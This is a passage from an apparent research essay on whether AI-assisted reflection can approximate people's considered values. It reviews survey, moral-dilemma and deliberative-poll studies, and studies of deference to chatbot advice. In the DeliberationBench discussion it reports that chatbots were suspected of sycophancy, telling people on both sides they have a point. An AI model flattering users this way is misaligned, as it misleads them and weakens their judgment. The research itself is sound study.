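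The delay also lets neighbours compare prices and agree on tactics. People might understate what they would pay to keep a future tariff low, or overstate it to get a vaccine onto the market. Such answers would be useless as a standard, however long people had spent on them. Whittington's team looked for tactical answers in group interviews after the Nigerian survey and found no sign of them.

The remaining mechanism is new information. Someone who learns overnight that cholera has broken out nearby has good reason to change her answer, and value extrapolation is meant to allow for that. But this is a change in knowledge, which she might have got from a leaflet in a minute, so it doesn't show that thinking for longer matters. New information can have played only a small part in the vaccine surveys that asked about it, since only 6% of overnight respondents in Kolkata and 2% in Hue used any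 other source of information.

### A gap large enough to measure

The prediction study by Evans and colleagues and, as the next section reports, many experiments on moral judgment found too small a difference between brief and long reflection. Questions about payment suit these experiments better because the answers are on a natural scale, separate groups answer the same question, and the direction of the difference is the same in most countries tested. The difference is also unlikely to be ordinary drift. Cook and colleagues cite four studies that put the same questions to new samples from the same population months or years apart. Average willingness to pay was stable in all four, in one case after allowing for changes in public attitudes.

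The gap is easier to see in averages than in answers to particular questions. Kolkata and Matlab together provide 20 comparisons between immediate and overnight respondents at the same price. On average across these comparisons, the share who would buy was about 9 percentage points lower among overnight respondents, well beyond what chance would produce. But at any single price, each group had only about 25 to 35 people, assuming respondents were spread evenly, and two groups of that size would differ by roughly 9 points by chance alone. The actual difference at a single price, ignoring direction, averaged about 10 points. The extra point is too little to measure how much of the gap a model's help had recovered. Researchers would need several times as many people per question, or would have to measure the shift in the average instead.

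The effect is so regular that a forecaster who knew nothing about cholera or household budgets could come close to the overnight average in many of these surveys by taking a third off every immediate answer. A model would have to beat that rule before its success showed that it understood anything about how people reflect. Ghana would be a good test because the rule fails there.

### Real purchases as an outside check

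Researchers can check what people at each tier say they would pay against behaviour by putting the item on sale, which they cannot do for most questions of value. If people overstate what they would pay, and a night to think lowers their answers, the overnight answers should be closer to what they would actually pay. Cook and colleagues thought that time to think could explain much of the difference between hypothetical and real payments, but they could not test this because they had no vaccines to sell.

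The indirect evidence is mixed. Cook and colleagues cite a study of a diabetes programme in which most of the difference between what people said they would buy and what they bought disappeared when the researchers ignored anyone who was less than absolutely sure. A night to think sometimes makes people surer, so it might have a similar benefit. But a survey in the Indian state of Kerala predicted fairly well which households would connect to a new water supply, so stated answers are not always too high. Where they are accurate, lowering them by a third would make them less accurate.

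*The effect of giving respondents time to think in a choice experiment* (Tilley, Logar and Günther, 2016) directly compared immediate answers with answers given after time to think. A municipality in South Africa had installed dry toilets that many rural households disliked, and was considering paying them to use the toilets and carry the collected urine to a local depot. The researchers showed 803 people cards describing different combinations of work and payment. Of these people, 177 had 24 hours to decide and the rest answered at once. The team then ran a real payment scheme in one of the communities.

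From the answers, the researchers estimated that the average person would make a weekly delivery of 20 litres, with a 30-minute walk and payment in cash, for 1.71 rand in the immediate group and 0.24 rand in the overnight group. When the real scheme offered 5 rand for a shorter walk, nobody came. At 10 rand, 48% of the households took part at least once, and at 20 rand 74% did, so a typical household actually needed around 10 rand. Both groups had greatly underestimated the payment they would need, and the overnight group, which had more time to think, was further off.

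The difference between the two groups' estimates was not statistically significant for the 30-minute walk, and it was small compared with the error they shared. The cards also never offered more than 5 rand, which may have kept both estimates low. So the result is weak evidence that reflection made people's answers worse, but it does not support the idea that a night's thought brings them close to real behaviour. Tilley and colleagues had expected the overnight group to notice how heavy the work was and demand more. Those respondents did give more attention to the walking distance and clearly preferred cash to goods, both of which the researchers considered accurate guides to the real scheme, but they still misjudged how much they would want to be paid.

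In both kinds of survey, people may have given money more weight after a night's thought. That would make them less willing to give it up for a vaccine and more willing to work for a small payment. In South Africa, the estimated influence of payment on choices was about twice as large in the overnight group, which fits this explanation, though here too less erratic answers could produce the same pattern. If people did give money more weight, reflection had a consistent effect on their answers, even though it made them more cautious in one setting and less cautious in the other.

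The households in the real scheme had up to four months to consider each offer and could learn from carrying the tanks, so their behaviour can represent a still longer tier of reflection, with experience added. Their price was many times higher than the overnight one, whereas extrapolating from the immediate answers to the overnight ones would have predicted a further fall.

Behaviour is a better check on forecasts of what people will do than on what they value. In Kumasi, some people offered less for a better toilet than they were already spending on sanitation, and most of them said they could manage small daily payments but not a monthly bill. People may also fail to buy something because they have no money on the day of the sale. Onwujekwe, Hanson and Fox-Rushby (2005) compared what Nigerians said they would pay for bed nets with what they bought, and asked in their title whether a divergence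 between the two must mean that the survey was biased. What someone buys can show that she misjudged her future choices, but if she wanted the vaccine and had spent her wages by the time it arrived, her earlier answer may still be the better guide to her values.

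## Randomised time to think: moral judgments

Giving people a night to think lowered the amount they said they would pay in most of the countries where economists tried it. Moral psychologists have varied thinking time far more often, but usually by only seconds or minutes, and they have rarely found a reliable difference in moral judgments.

Most of the experiments use sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by harming one. In the Switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the Footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the man. The psychologist Joshua Greene explains this with a dual-process theory. The thought of pushing someone provokes a quick emotional reaction, which people can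 override only with slower, effortful thinking. In his account, quick reactions tend to produce deontological judgments, which appeal to rights and duties, while slow thinking tends to produce utilitarian ones, which appeal to the best overall outcome. If Greene is right, people with more time should be more willing to sacrifice one person for several, and experimenters would know in advance how the top tier will differ from the brief tier.

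### Seconds against minutes

In *Time and moral judgment*, Suter and Hertwig (2011) gave 67 psychology students in Basel ten dilemmas and asked whether the proposed action was morally right. Half had to answer within eight seconds, while the others had to wait three minutes before answering. Three of the dilemmas involved personally killing someone as a means of saving others, for example smothering a baby whose crying would reveal a hiding place to enemy soldiers. On these, 52% of the hurried answers were "no", compared with 31% of the slow ones. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other seven dilemmas.

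A gap of 21 percentage points would be ample for a sandwiching experiment, but three minutes of reasoning probably didn't produce it. In a second experiment, 80 students either answered as quickly as they could or took as long as they liked. Those who could take their time spent 12 seconds on average and said "no" to the same three dilemmas 32% of the time, about as often as the people who had waited three minutes. Another group spent the three minutes on a distracting task, then answered intuitively, and said "no" 31% of the time. Suter and Hertwig suggest that these people thought unconsciously during the distraction, though their first reaction may just have faded. Either way, they reached the slow answer without consciously weighing arguments, so a model that supplied arguments would be giving people something the top tier hadn't needed.

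A much larger experiment, reported in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög et al., 2016), did not find the effect. It compared 543 people who answered under time pressure with 559 who had to wait. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time and the delayed group 45.3%. The difference was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction to the one Greene's theory predicts. These averages cover a mixture of dilemmas, so they don't rule out an effect on the few kinds where Suter and Hertwig found one.

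### Puzzles and arguments

In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tried to make people more reflective without setting time limits. Their first experiment used the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Half of the participants attempted the puzzles before judging three dilemmas, and half attempted them afterwards. For each dilemma, they rated the utilitarian action from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). People who attempted the puzzles first gave ratings about half a point higher, and within that group, those who solved more puzzles gave more utilitarian ratings.

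Other researchers have not reproduced the difference. Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene*, describes two earlier failed replications, by Attie and Knobe in 2017 and by Fereday in 2019, and adds a third.

| Experiment | People | Puzzles first | Dilemmas first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton, Ungar and Greene | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 | +0.52 |
| Attie and Knobe | 298 | 3.19 | 2.99 | +0.20 |
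| Fereday | 84 | 3.54 | 3.66 | −0.12 |
| Pereira | 160 | 2.74 | 2.96 | −0.22 |

If we weight the three replications by sample size, the average difference is 0.03 points. With more than 500 people in total, an effect of half a point would very likely have shown up. The original team found the effect again in 2014 with another dilemma, but in a sample of only 17 people.

To give the effect a better chance, Pereira had used puzzles less familiar than the bat-and-ball puzzle, which many people who take online surveys already know and can answer without reflecting. But about 62% of his participants thought or were sure that they had seen the dilemmas before, and people who knew the dilemmas better found the sacrifice more acceptable (a correlation of .30). Perhaps they had already thought about such cases, or perhaps people who come across trolley problems differ in other ways. In any case, familiarity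 with the dilemmas was more closely related to the ratings than the puzzles were. Many participants would therefore not belong in a brief tier, however quickly they answered.

The second experiment by Paxton and colleagues is closer to what a sandwiching study would need, because it varied both the time people had to think and the strength of the argument they considered. Participants read about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex. Most people condemn this and keep condemning it even when they cannot say why. Participants then read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong, and judged the case either immediately or after time to reflect. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among people who had time to reflect. We would hope to see this pattern if reflection helps people respond to good reasons in particular.

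This finding has not replicated either. Herec, Sykora and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment twice with Czech students, publishing their plans in advance. Participants had either no extra time to think or two minutes. In the first experiment, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time made a difference. In the second, with 717, the strong argument was slightly more persuasive than the weak one, but its advantage was no greater after two minutes than immediately. Herec and colleagues conclude that the combined effect of time and argument either does not exist or depends on the sample or the setting.

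### Sixty-eight studies together

Individual failures to replicate might be due to chance, but the results are much the same across the literature as a whole. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies of sacrificial dilemmas with 14,003 participants. Some studies limited or extended the time people had. Others kept people's minds busy, for instance by having them memorise a dot pattern while they judged, or tired them out beforehand. The rest encouraged or discouraged reflection through instructions or puzzles.

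On average, people in the more reflective conditions gave judgments that were 0.06 standard deviations more utilitarian, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, a shift of that size would change the answers of two or three people in a hundred. The shift in the vaccine surveys was three or four times as large. An experimenter would need about 4,400 people in each tier to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06, and measuring how much of the gap between tiers a model's help has closed would be much harder.

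Even this small figure may be too high. Small studies that contradicted Greene's theory were noticeably rare, which suggests that researchers or journals had left some unpublished. One standard correction for this lowers the estimate to −0.02, and another lowers it to −0.11 but tends to overcorrect. The effect was only 0.03 for dilemmas involving personal violence, which Greene considers the best test.

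Some subgroups showed larger effects. The effect was 0.15 among students and 0.15 in European samples, and Suter and Hertwig's participants were European students. It was 0.11 in studies that confirmed that their treatment had worked, usually by checking that people told to reflect took longer to answer, so the overall average may include some experiments in which people did not reflect more than usual. But with this many subgroups, a few will show large effects by chance, and Rehren notes that nobody had predicted the differences by region or type of participant. Studies that combined several methods, which should have been the most powerful, found a small effect in the wrong direction (−0.09).

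Rehren set out to test Greene's theory, and his result has a narrower meaning for value extrapolation. The "reflective" participants in these studies had typically thought for a few minutes at most. Many of the studies compared ordinary answers with those of people who were rushed or distracted, without adding any reflection. The pooled result therefore shows that the first few minutes of unaided thought do not reliably separate one tier from another, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of a weekend of reflection.

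### What people have to think about

Someone who thinks alone about the Footbridge case for three minutes has only the story and any reasons she already had. In other experiments with the trolley cases, a two-minute wait by itself did not change judgments, but considering arguments against the usual answer did, mainly in the Switch case.

Instructions can also push reflection in different directions. Simpson (2024) found that telling people to rely on reason made them more utilitarian, whether they would have to sacrifice someone else or themselves, and a preregistered replication found the same. But Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes experiments in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms and no more sensitive to consequences. Participants told to rely on reason may also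 guess which answer the experimenter hopes for. Designers of a top tier therefore need to word its instructions carefully, since the wording may determine which judgments that tier reaches.

The way researchers present the cases can matter more than an instruction to reflect. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports an online experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases. On a six-point scale, 62% of the pairs initially got two different ratings. The study then compared three ways of letting people reconsider. One group saw the cases again one at a time, and another saw each pair together. A third group also saw the pairs together, but first looked at their own earlier ratings and said whether these were consistent. The inconsistency score below adds up the differences within the five pairs, so it runs from 0 to 25.

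| How people reconsidered | Score before | Score after | Average reduction | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One case at a time | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% | 38% |
| Pairs together | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% | 52% |
| Pairs together, after a consistency check | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% | 51% |

Showing the pairs together had a clear effect of 0.27 standard deviations, several times Rehren's pooled figure, although the two measure different things. The extra benefit of the consistency check could have been due to chance (p = .069), and the check did not raise the share of pairs that people fully resolved. Some people corrected inconsistent pairs without acknowledging a problem, and others acknowledged an inconsistency but did not correct it.

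Part of the reason may be that people are poor judges of their own consistency. Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) asked *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* and found that they do, in two samples representative of the UK population, of 814 and 1,623 people. This suggests that a model in the assisted tier could have the modest task of finding two of a person's answers that seem to conflict and putting the cases side by side, without recommending an answer to either. It is an open question whether this would do more than a well-designed screen, which would make a good baseline because it needs so few resources.

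Much longer reflection with much richer material does appear to change people's views. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) compared 137 Princeton students taking a semester-long moral philosophy course with 62 students who were not. Both groups rated the same controversies, such as eating meat, abortion and reparations for slavery, at the start and end of the semester. The philosophy students moved their ratings 0.26 points further on a seven-point scale and were more likely to switch sides.

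The students had chosen the course, so this was not a randomised experiment, although the two groups started with similar views and similar attitudes to reasoning. The researchers had also asked about seatbelt laws and vaccine mandates, which the lecturer then ran out of time to cover, and they found no change on those two issues. If a semester of practice in moral reasoning were enough to change students' views, their views on the omitted topics should have moved too. With only two such topics the evidence is thin, but it suggests that students changed their views because of the particular arguments and evidence they met.

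The top tier of a sandwiching experiment therefore needs more than time. Its members should also get briefings, opposing arguments and related cases to compare. But a gap between tiers could then come entirely from this material. To test for this, experimenters could give some of the brief tier the same briefing, with only a few minutes to read it. If they match the top tier, the briefing closed the gap without long reflection, and a model that also closed it would have achieved little.

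### Changes that cancel out

Nearly all of these studies tested for a shift in one direction. Suppose 100 people are evenly divided over a question, and after reflection 15 move from no to yes and 15 from yes to no. Although 30 people have changed their minds, the group's average is the same, and a comparison between separate groups of brief and long reflectors would find no difference.

Something like this may have happened in *Does Momentary Outcome-Based Reflection Shape Bioethical Views?* (Isern-Mas, Bystranowski and colleagues, 2024), a study of real controversies. Participants gave their views on seven issues, including abortion, vaccines and genetically modified organisms. A week later they reflected on a factual question behind one of the issues, then gave their views on all seven again. For abortion, the question was at what stage of pregnancy a fetus can feel pain. The study tested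 whether thinking about consequences makes people more progressive, as some philosophers have expected, or brings them closer to agreement.

In the first experiment, people's views on the issue they had reflected on became more progressive. In the second, larger experiment, views moved about equally in both directions, as Isern-Mas reports in *Consequences and Convictions*, a summary for the Cognitive Science Society. Across the two experiments, reflection changed neither the average view nor the amount of disagreement. If the team had stopped after the first experiment, they would have reported a shift in the average that probably wasn't real.

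However, a statistical analysis of individual answers found signs that people did reason from consequences. Isern-Mas and colleagues suspect that this reasoning produced no overall shift because people reached their own answers to the factual questions. People who decided that a fetus feels pain early in pregnancy would have a reason to become less permissive, which could offset the opposite change among those who decided that it feels pain only late. If a model gave everyone the same well-supported answer, their views might shift overall, but the cause would be the information rather than further thought.

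Carelessness and changes of mood would also produce movement in both directions, since people asked the same moral question twice, weeks apart, often give somewhat different answers. To allow for this, Isern-Mas and colleagues used the six issues each person had not reflected on as a comparison, and Oktar and colleagues used students outside the philosophy course. Oktar's team also measured how far each person moved regardless of direction, so opposite changes could not cancel out. The extra 0.26 points they found is therefore better evidence for individual change than any of the null averages is against it.

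In Rehren's data, results within the same study differed much more than chance would explain. This excess accounted for about 81% of all the variation, while differences between studies accounted for 2%. Reflection may have pushed judgments on some dilemmas one way and on others the opposite way, even among similar participants. In the experiment by Tinghög and colleagues, for example, 66% of the hurried group and 59% of the delayed group gave the utilitarian answer to the Switch case, a larger difference than in the overall averages. This is one result picked from several, so it proves little, but it is a reason to report each question separately before averaging.

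Hidden changes of this kind are more useful for the prediction version of the design than for the assistance version. A forecaster can try to predict which individuals will change their minds, and researchers can check the forecasts against the same people's later answers if they allow for ordinary drift. The assistance version compares two groups of different people, whose averages could match whether or not the help was any good. Researchers would have to divide both groups by something that predicts the direction of change, such as beliefs about fetal pain, and compare the matching subgroups.

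## Assisted people compared with citizens who deliberated for days

Deliberative polls give people the time and material for reflection that a top tier needs. The political scientist James Fishkin developed them in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. This is very close to value extrapolation, except that the participants actually do the reflecting. Organisers have held more than 150 such polls in 50 countries, according to Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* Some polls have published results for dozens of questions, so researchers can use those results as a top tier instead of paying to run their own poll. The same three researchers did this when they compared participants in four polls with people who had talked to a language model for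 about ten minutes.

### A weekend in Dallas

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail one of the four polls, America in One Room, which Wali and Tayyab tried to simulate. The poll brought a random sample of registered voters to Dallas in September 2019. Before they saw any material, participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). They then received a booklet, which experts with opposing views had checked, containing the best arguments for and against each proposal. From Thursday afternoon to Sunday lunchtime, they alternated between discussions in groups of about 13 and plenary sessions, where panels of competing experts answered the groups' questions. Just before leaving, they rated the proposals again.

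Several features make the final ratings suitable for a top tier. Moderators kept their views to themselves, and nobody voted or tried to reach a consensus. Participants gave their ratings in confidential questionnaires, so they had little reason to go along with their group. A control group of 844 people who didn't attend answered the same questions at about the same times, and their answers hardly changed. This suggests that the changes in participants' answers probably came from the event and not from that month's news.

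How much people changed depended heavily on the proposal, as these average ratings show.

| Proposal | Democrats, before | Democrats, after | Republicans, before | Republicans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 | 2.39 | 7.05 | 4.72 |
| Keep protecting immigrants brought to the US as children | 8.74 | 9.25 | 4.64 | 6.11 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.10 | 7.94 | 3.50 | 2.96 |
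| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.35 | 6.49 | 4.61 | 4.58 |

Over a long weekend of deliberation, the average Republican moved from clear support to slight opposition on refugees. On capital gains, neither party's average moved by more than 0.14 points. The deliberators' views are not a usable top tier on that question, because there is almost no gap between views before and after deliberation for a model's help to close.

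It is unclear which part of the weekend changes people's opinions. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls that tested the parts separately and found little or no change among people who received only the information. But in citizens' juries, a similar event, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) found that opinions changed more while people were informing themselves and reflecting than during the formal discussions. In the South Korean poll on nuclear reactors, too, the small overall shift came before the three days of deliberation. This matters for assistance because a model can easily supply information but may be a poor substitute for a dozen people who disagree.

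Some effects of the Dallas weekend lasted. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed the participants and the control group again about a year later and found significant differences in voting intentions (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*).

### Ten minutes with a model

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls to judge whether chatbots have a good influence on people's opinions. People with different politics will disagree about which opinions are improvements, but they may agree that balanced briefings and discussion are a fair way to change someone's mind. It is therefore reassuring if a chatbot moves opinions in the same directions as deliberation does, and a reason to investigate if it moves them in the opposite directions. The paper does not treat a perfect match as the goal, since a model might sometimes inform people better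 than a poll does.

The benchmark consists of 65 proposals from four polls with 2,460 American participants in total. Twenty-nine come from America in One Room events in 2019, 2021 and 2022 and concern taxes, benefits, energy and elections. The other 36 come from a 2023 forum on how chatbots should behave, for example whether they should be able to have romantic relationships with users.

The team recruited 4,088 other Americans online for the experiment. Each person rated the proposals on one of 12 topics, talked to one of six models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1), and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, while the rest, a control group, talked about travel. The team did not tell the models to persuade anyone, and suggested an opening message that asked the model to be a discussion partner. On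 average, conversations about the topic lasted ten minutes and participants sent 6.6 messages.

About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals, though these figures count movement in either direction and include ordinary wavering. For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average shift after conversations with the average shift in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the conversations too, both for politics (p = 0.02) and for chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no sign of this association (p = 0.46 and 0.26).

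The six models had very similar effects on opinions, even though participants rated DeepSeek as accurate, compelling and enjoyable and rated GPT-5 lower on most counts. Researchers evidently cannot learn how an assistant affects people's judgments by asking how much people liked it.

Disagreement fell in the polls but not after the conversations. The standard deviation of people's ratings fell by 0.13 points in the polls, but rose by 0.11 after conversations about politics and by 0.10 after those about chatbots. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink after the conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). The increase in spread may not be due to discussing the topic, because it was not significantly larger than the change in the control group (p = 0.07). Either way, the conversations did not reproduce one of the main effects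 of deliberation, a reduction in disagreement.

Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models were sycophantic. If a model tells supporters and opponents alike that they have a point, neither side has much reason to move towards the other. The experiment did not test this explanation, and it is also plausible that people move closer together because they meet. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for this. Its participants discussed a policy in groups of three, and opinions within the groups converged whether or not people had prepared with a model's help. *Can LLMs deliberate?* (2026) reports that, by contrast, the spread of views grows when models deliberate with each other. So an assisted tier could match the top tier's average and still give a wrong estimate of how much people would disagree after reflection.

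### From an association to a share of the gap

DeliberationBench has rough counterparts of all three tiers. The online participants serve as the brief tier before their conversation and the assisted tier after it, and the poll participants serve as the top tier. But the experiment does not measure how much of the gap between the brief and top tiers the conversations closed.

Suppose deliberation changes average support for three proposals by +2, +1 and −1 points, and conversations change it by +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1. The two sets of shifts are perfectly correlated, but those from the conversations are only a tenth as large. If we add half a point to each of the conversations' shifts, the correlation is still perfect, although support for the third proposal now rises and deliberation lowered it. Hewitt and colleagues point out that chance variation in both sets of shifts can also make the correlation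 too low. To calculate R, the share of the gap recovered, we need to know how far people's answers are from the top tier's before and after the conversation.

Those distances would be hard to interpret here because the tiers consist of different people questioned years apart. Some online participants may already have held the views that poll participants reached only after deliberating for a weekend in 2019, which would leave a smaller gap to close. The team tried to limit this problem by leaving out issues on which the relevant facts had changed. These included immigration, where deliberation had produced some of its largest shifts, so the gaps on the remaining proposals may be smaller.

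The comparison also uses net shifts, in which opposite changes of mind cancel out. DeliberationBench would therefore not distinguish a conversation that changed nobody's mind from a weekend of deliberation in which equal numbers of people switched sides in each direction.

There is also no noise ceiling, because only one group deliberated on each set of proposals. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume another random sample would have changed its mind in roughly the same way. Researchers could partly check this with the existing data by splitting one poll's discussion groups in half and comparing the two halves' final ratings, though both halves would have read the same booklet and heard the same experts.

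The most serious omission is a group that spent ten minutes on the same topic without a model. Hewitt and colleagues argue that their control group rules out the effect of people thinking about the issue independently, but people chatting about holidays have little opportunity to think about the estate tax. The participants who discussed their topic may have changed their minds because they paid attention to it for ten minutes, or because they learned basic facts they could have read in a leaflet. Hewitt and colleagues cite Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who found that talking to an AI system increases people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet does.

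### Agreement without reflection

A high value of R would not prove that the assisted people had reflected. Suppose a model forecasts the top tier's answers and presents them as recommendations. If people follow these recommendations, the gap closes, but the experiment has measured only the quality of the forecasts and people's willingness to accept them.

People do seem willing to follow moral advice from an AI. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave participants in the UK everyday dilemmas in which selfishness conflicts with consideration for others. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would fetch $300 online. In the first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice before answering on a 100-point scale. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came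 from a philosopher. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice, and the supposed author made no significant difference.

The second study, with 490 people, tested whether an adviser's record affects its influence. Participants first asked a chatbot for help with problems of their choice. It gave some people sensible answers and others absurd ones, such as recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work. The chatbot then advised everyone on a dilemma they had already answered, using the sensible advice from the first study. People who had seen the absurd answers trusted the chatbot much less than the others did, but its advice changed their judgments just as much.

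Landes and colleagues conclude from the third study that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. Without that study, the result above could mean that people ignore the adviser and weigh the reasons, which is what we would want. The chatbot recommended the selfish option to 663 people and gave good reasons, no reasons or ridiculous ones (for example, that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200). The recommendation without reasons moved people 7 points towards selfishness, and the one with good reasons was not significantly more persuasive. Ridiculous reasons moved people 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues point to a similar result by Krügel and colleagues (2026), who used a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others.

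Reasons may still have had some effect in the third study. The published averages imply that good reasons moved people by about 10 points, and the study was too small to detect a difference of 3 points reliably. The reasons were also fairly obvious, such as that an extra $100 would be useful. On a complicated question such as how to regulate chatbots, arguments may have more influence because people have not already thought of them. But most of the effect in this study came from the recommendation alone, and anyone designing a sandwiching experiment that allowed recommendations would have to assume that the same could happen there.

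Deference could account for some of the DeliberationBench result. The six models were released after all four polls and may have learned the results in training. The models also tend to have similar political leanings, which could happen to favour the positions that deliberators move towards. Kroner Dale and colleagues accept that a model might move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. But the change in spread counts against simple deference. If everyone had followed the same recommendations, their opinions would have become more alike, and they did not. Sycophancy, which is equally far from reflection, fits that result better.

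Giving people more time to think after they hear the advice does not reliably solve the problem. In their 2025 studies, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 hard questions each, on law, surgery and Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question checking them online. Half also received a GPT-4-generated list of points to research. The model's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, so their research left them no better off than accepting every answer would have. The research also made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong and even when the researchers paid a $15 bonus for each question participants answered correctly.

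Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Once people expected the model to be right, they treated support for part of its answer as support for all of it. A separate group of ten people who searched the web without seeing the model's answers also scored 73%, and the best two outperformed all 106 of the others. This is weak evidence because the group was small and not part of the randomised comparison, but there was no sign that the model's answers had helped. The same bias would be harder to notice in an experiment on values because there is no answer key. Someone who hears the model's view on assisted dying and then has an hour to think about it may spend that time finding reasons to agree.

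Showing people both sides helps a little. In the other 2025 study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for each of the two possible answers before talking to it. They moved about a third less towards the model's preferred answer than the other participants, and they were right more often when the model was wrong. But their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73% against 69%).

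### Questions instead of recommendations

A model that only asks questions gives people no recommendation to defer to. Li and colleagues tested such a model with 1,173 Americans and included the comparison that DeliberationBench lacks. Participants read a short, neutral introduction to one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, adding a work requirement to Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public. They rated their support on a seven-point scale and then spent seven minutes in one of three ways.

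The first group talked to a model, answering its questions about what they thought, which beliefs they knew to be true and which they were assuming, and how someone on the other side might reason. Its instructions were to stay neutral and not press anyone to change their mind. The second group answered the same questions alone, in writing. The third watched an unrelated video. Everyone then rated the policy again, discussed it by text in groups of three, and rated it a final time.

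| | Questions from a model | Writing alone | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average change over the whole session | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The video group shows how much ratings change when people do nothing to reconsider them. The share of people who changed their rating was about 6 percentage points higher after writing alone than in the video group, and 13 points higher after the model's questions. If Li and colleagues had compared the model only with the video, they would have attributed all 13 points to it, although writing alone produced nearly half of that increase. A similar part of the effect of the conversations in DeliberationBench may come from people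 simply thinking about the topic.

By the end of the session, all three groups had changed by about the same amount and, on average, in a similar direction. These results fit Li and colleagues' view that the model's questions brought forward changes the discussion would otherwise have produced. If so, the model did what help in the assisted tier is supposed to do. But equal amounts of change don't show that people ended up where discussion alone would have taken them. A sandwiching analysis would have to check whether the ratings people gave after the model's questions were closer to the final ratings of comparable people who had watched the video. The top tier would also be modest, since the whole session lasted about half an hour.

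Solitary reflection had a different effect, not just a weaker one. People who wrote alone became slightly more extreme than those who watched the video, perhaps because they rehearsed arguments for what they already believed. People who talked to the model reported understanding the other side's reasons slightly better than either other group did.

Questions can also reveal what a person cares about, which a forecaster needs to know. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a system that learns what someone means by respectful behaviour. Their 21 participants watched a simulated character picking apples near its neighbours' orchards and explained whether it was being respectful. The system, which used GPT-4 Turbo, guessed which features each person was relying on and suggested others to consider, such as whether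 the character helped to pick up litter. It then tried to predict the participants' judgments of new scenes.

The system scored 68% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. When it used only what people had told it before it began suggesting features, it scored 59%. People's ideas of respect differed so much that a neural network trained on everyone's judgments together did no better than guessing (48%). For questions like this, the prediction version of the design has to begin by finding out what each person cares about. But the gain from 59% to 68% may not come from reflection, because the later stages of the dialogue also gave the system more examples to learn from. People also judged the new scenes after the dialogue, so the system may have been predicting ideas it had given them. A group that judged the scenes without any dialogue would have shown how much the suggestions had changed people's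 standards.

Even neutral questions can therefore steer people by drawing their attention to some considerations and not others. Questions also cannot make up for missing knowledge. The model used by Li and colleagues had no web access, and it told people who wanted facts to look them up. A model that only asks questions would not supply new arguments either, like those that apparently changed the Princeton philosophy students' views. In Dallas, the booklet and the experts gave participants facts and arguments, while the moderators made sure each group considered both sides. A model could do both jobs by presenting the best case for each side and asking what the person thinks of it, without recommending an answer. If people helped this way came closer to the top tier than people who had the same briefing but no model, deference would be a much less likely explanation.

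## Whether longer reflection can serve as the standard

In the exam experiment by Bowman and colleagues, experts were a sound standard because they got more questions right than laypeople. We have no such proof that the top tier's answers are better on questions of value. If a week of reading and discussion changes people's opinions without improving them, a model that helps others reach the same opinions has not done them any good.

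### Changes of mind without reasons

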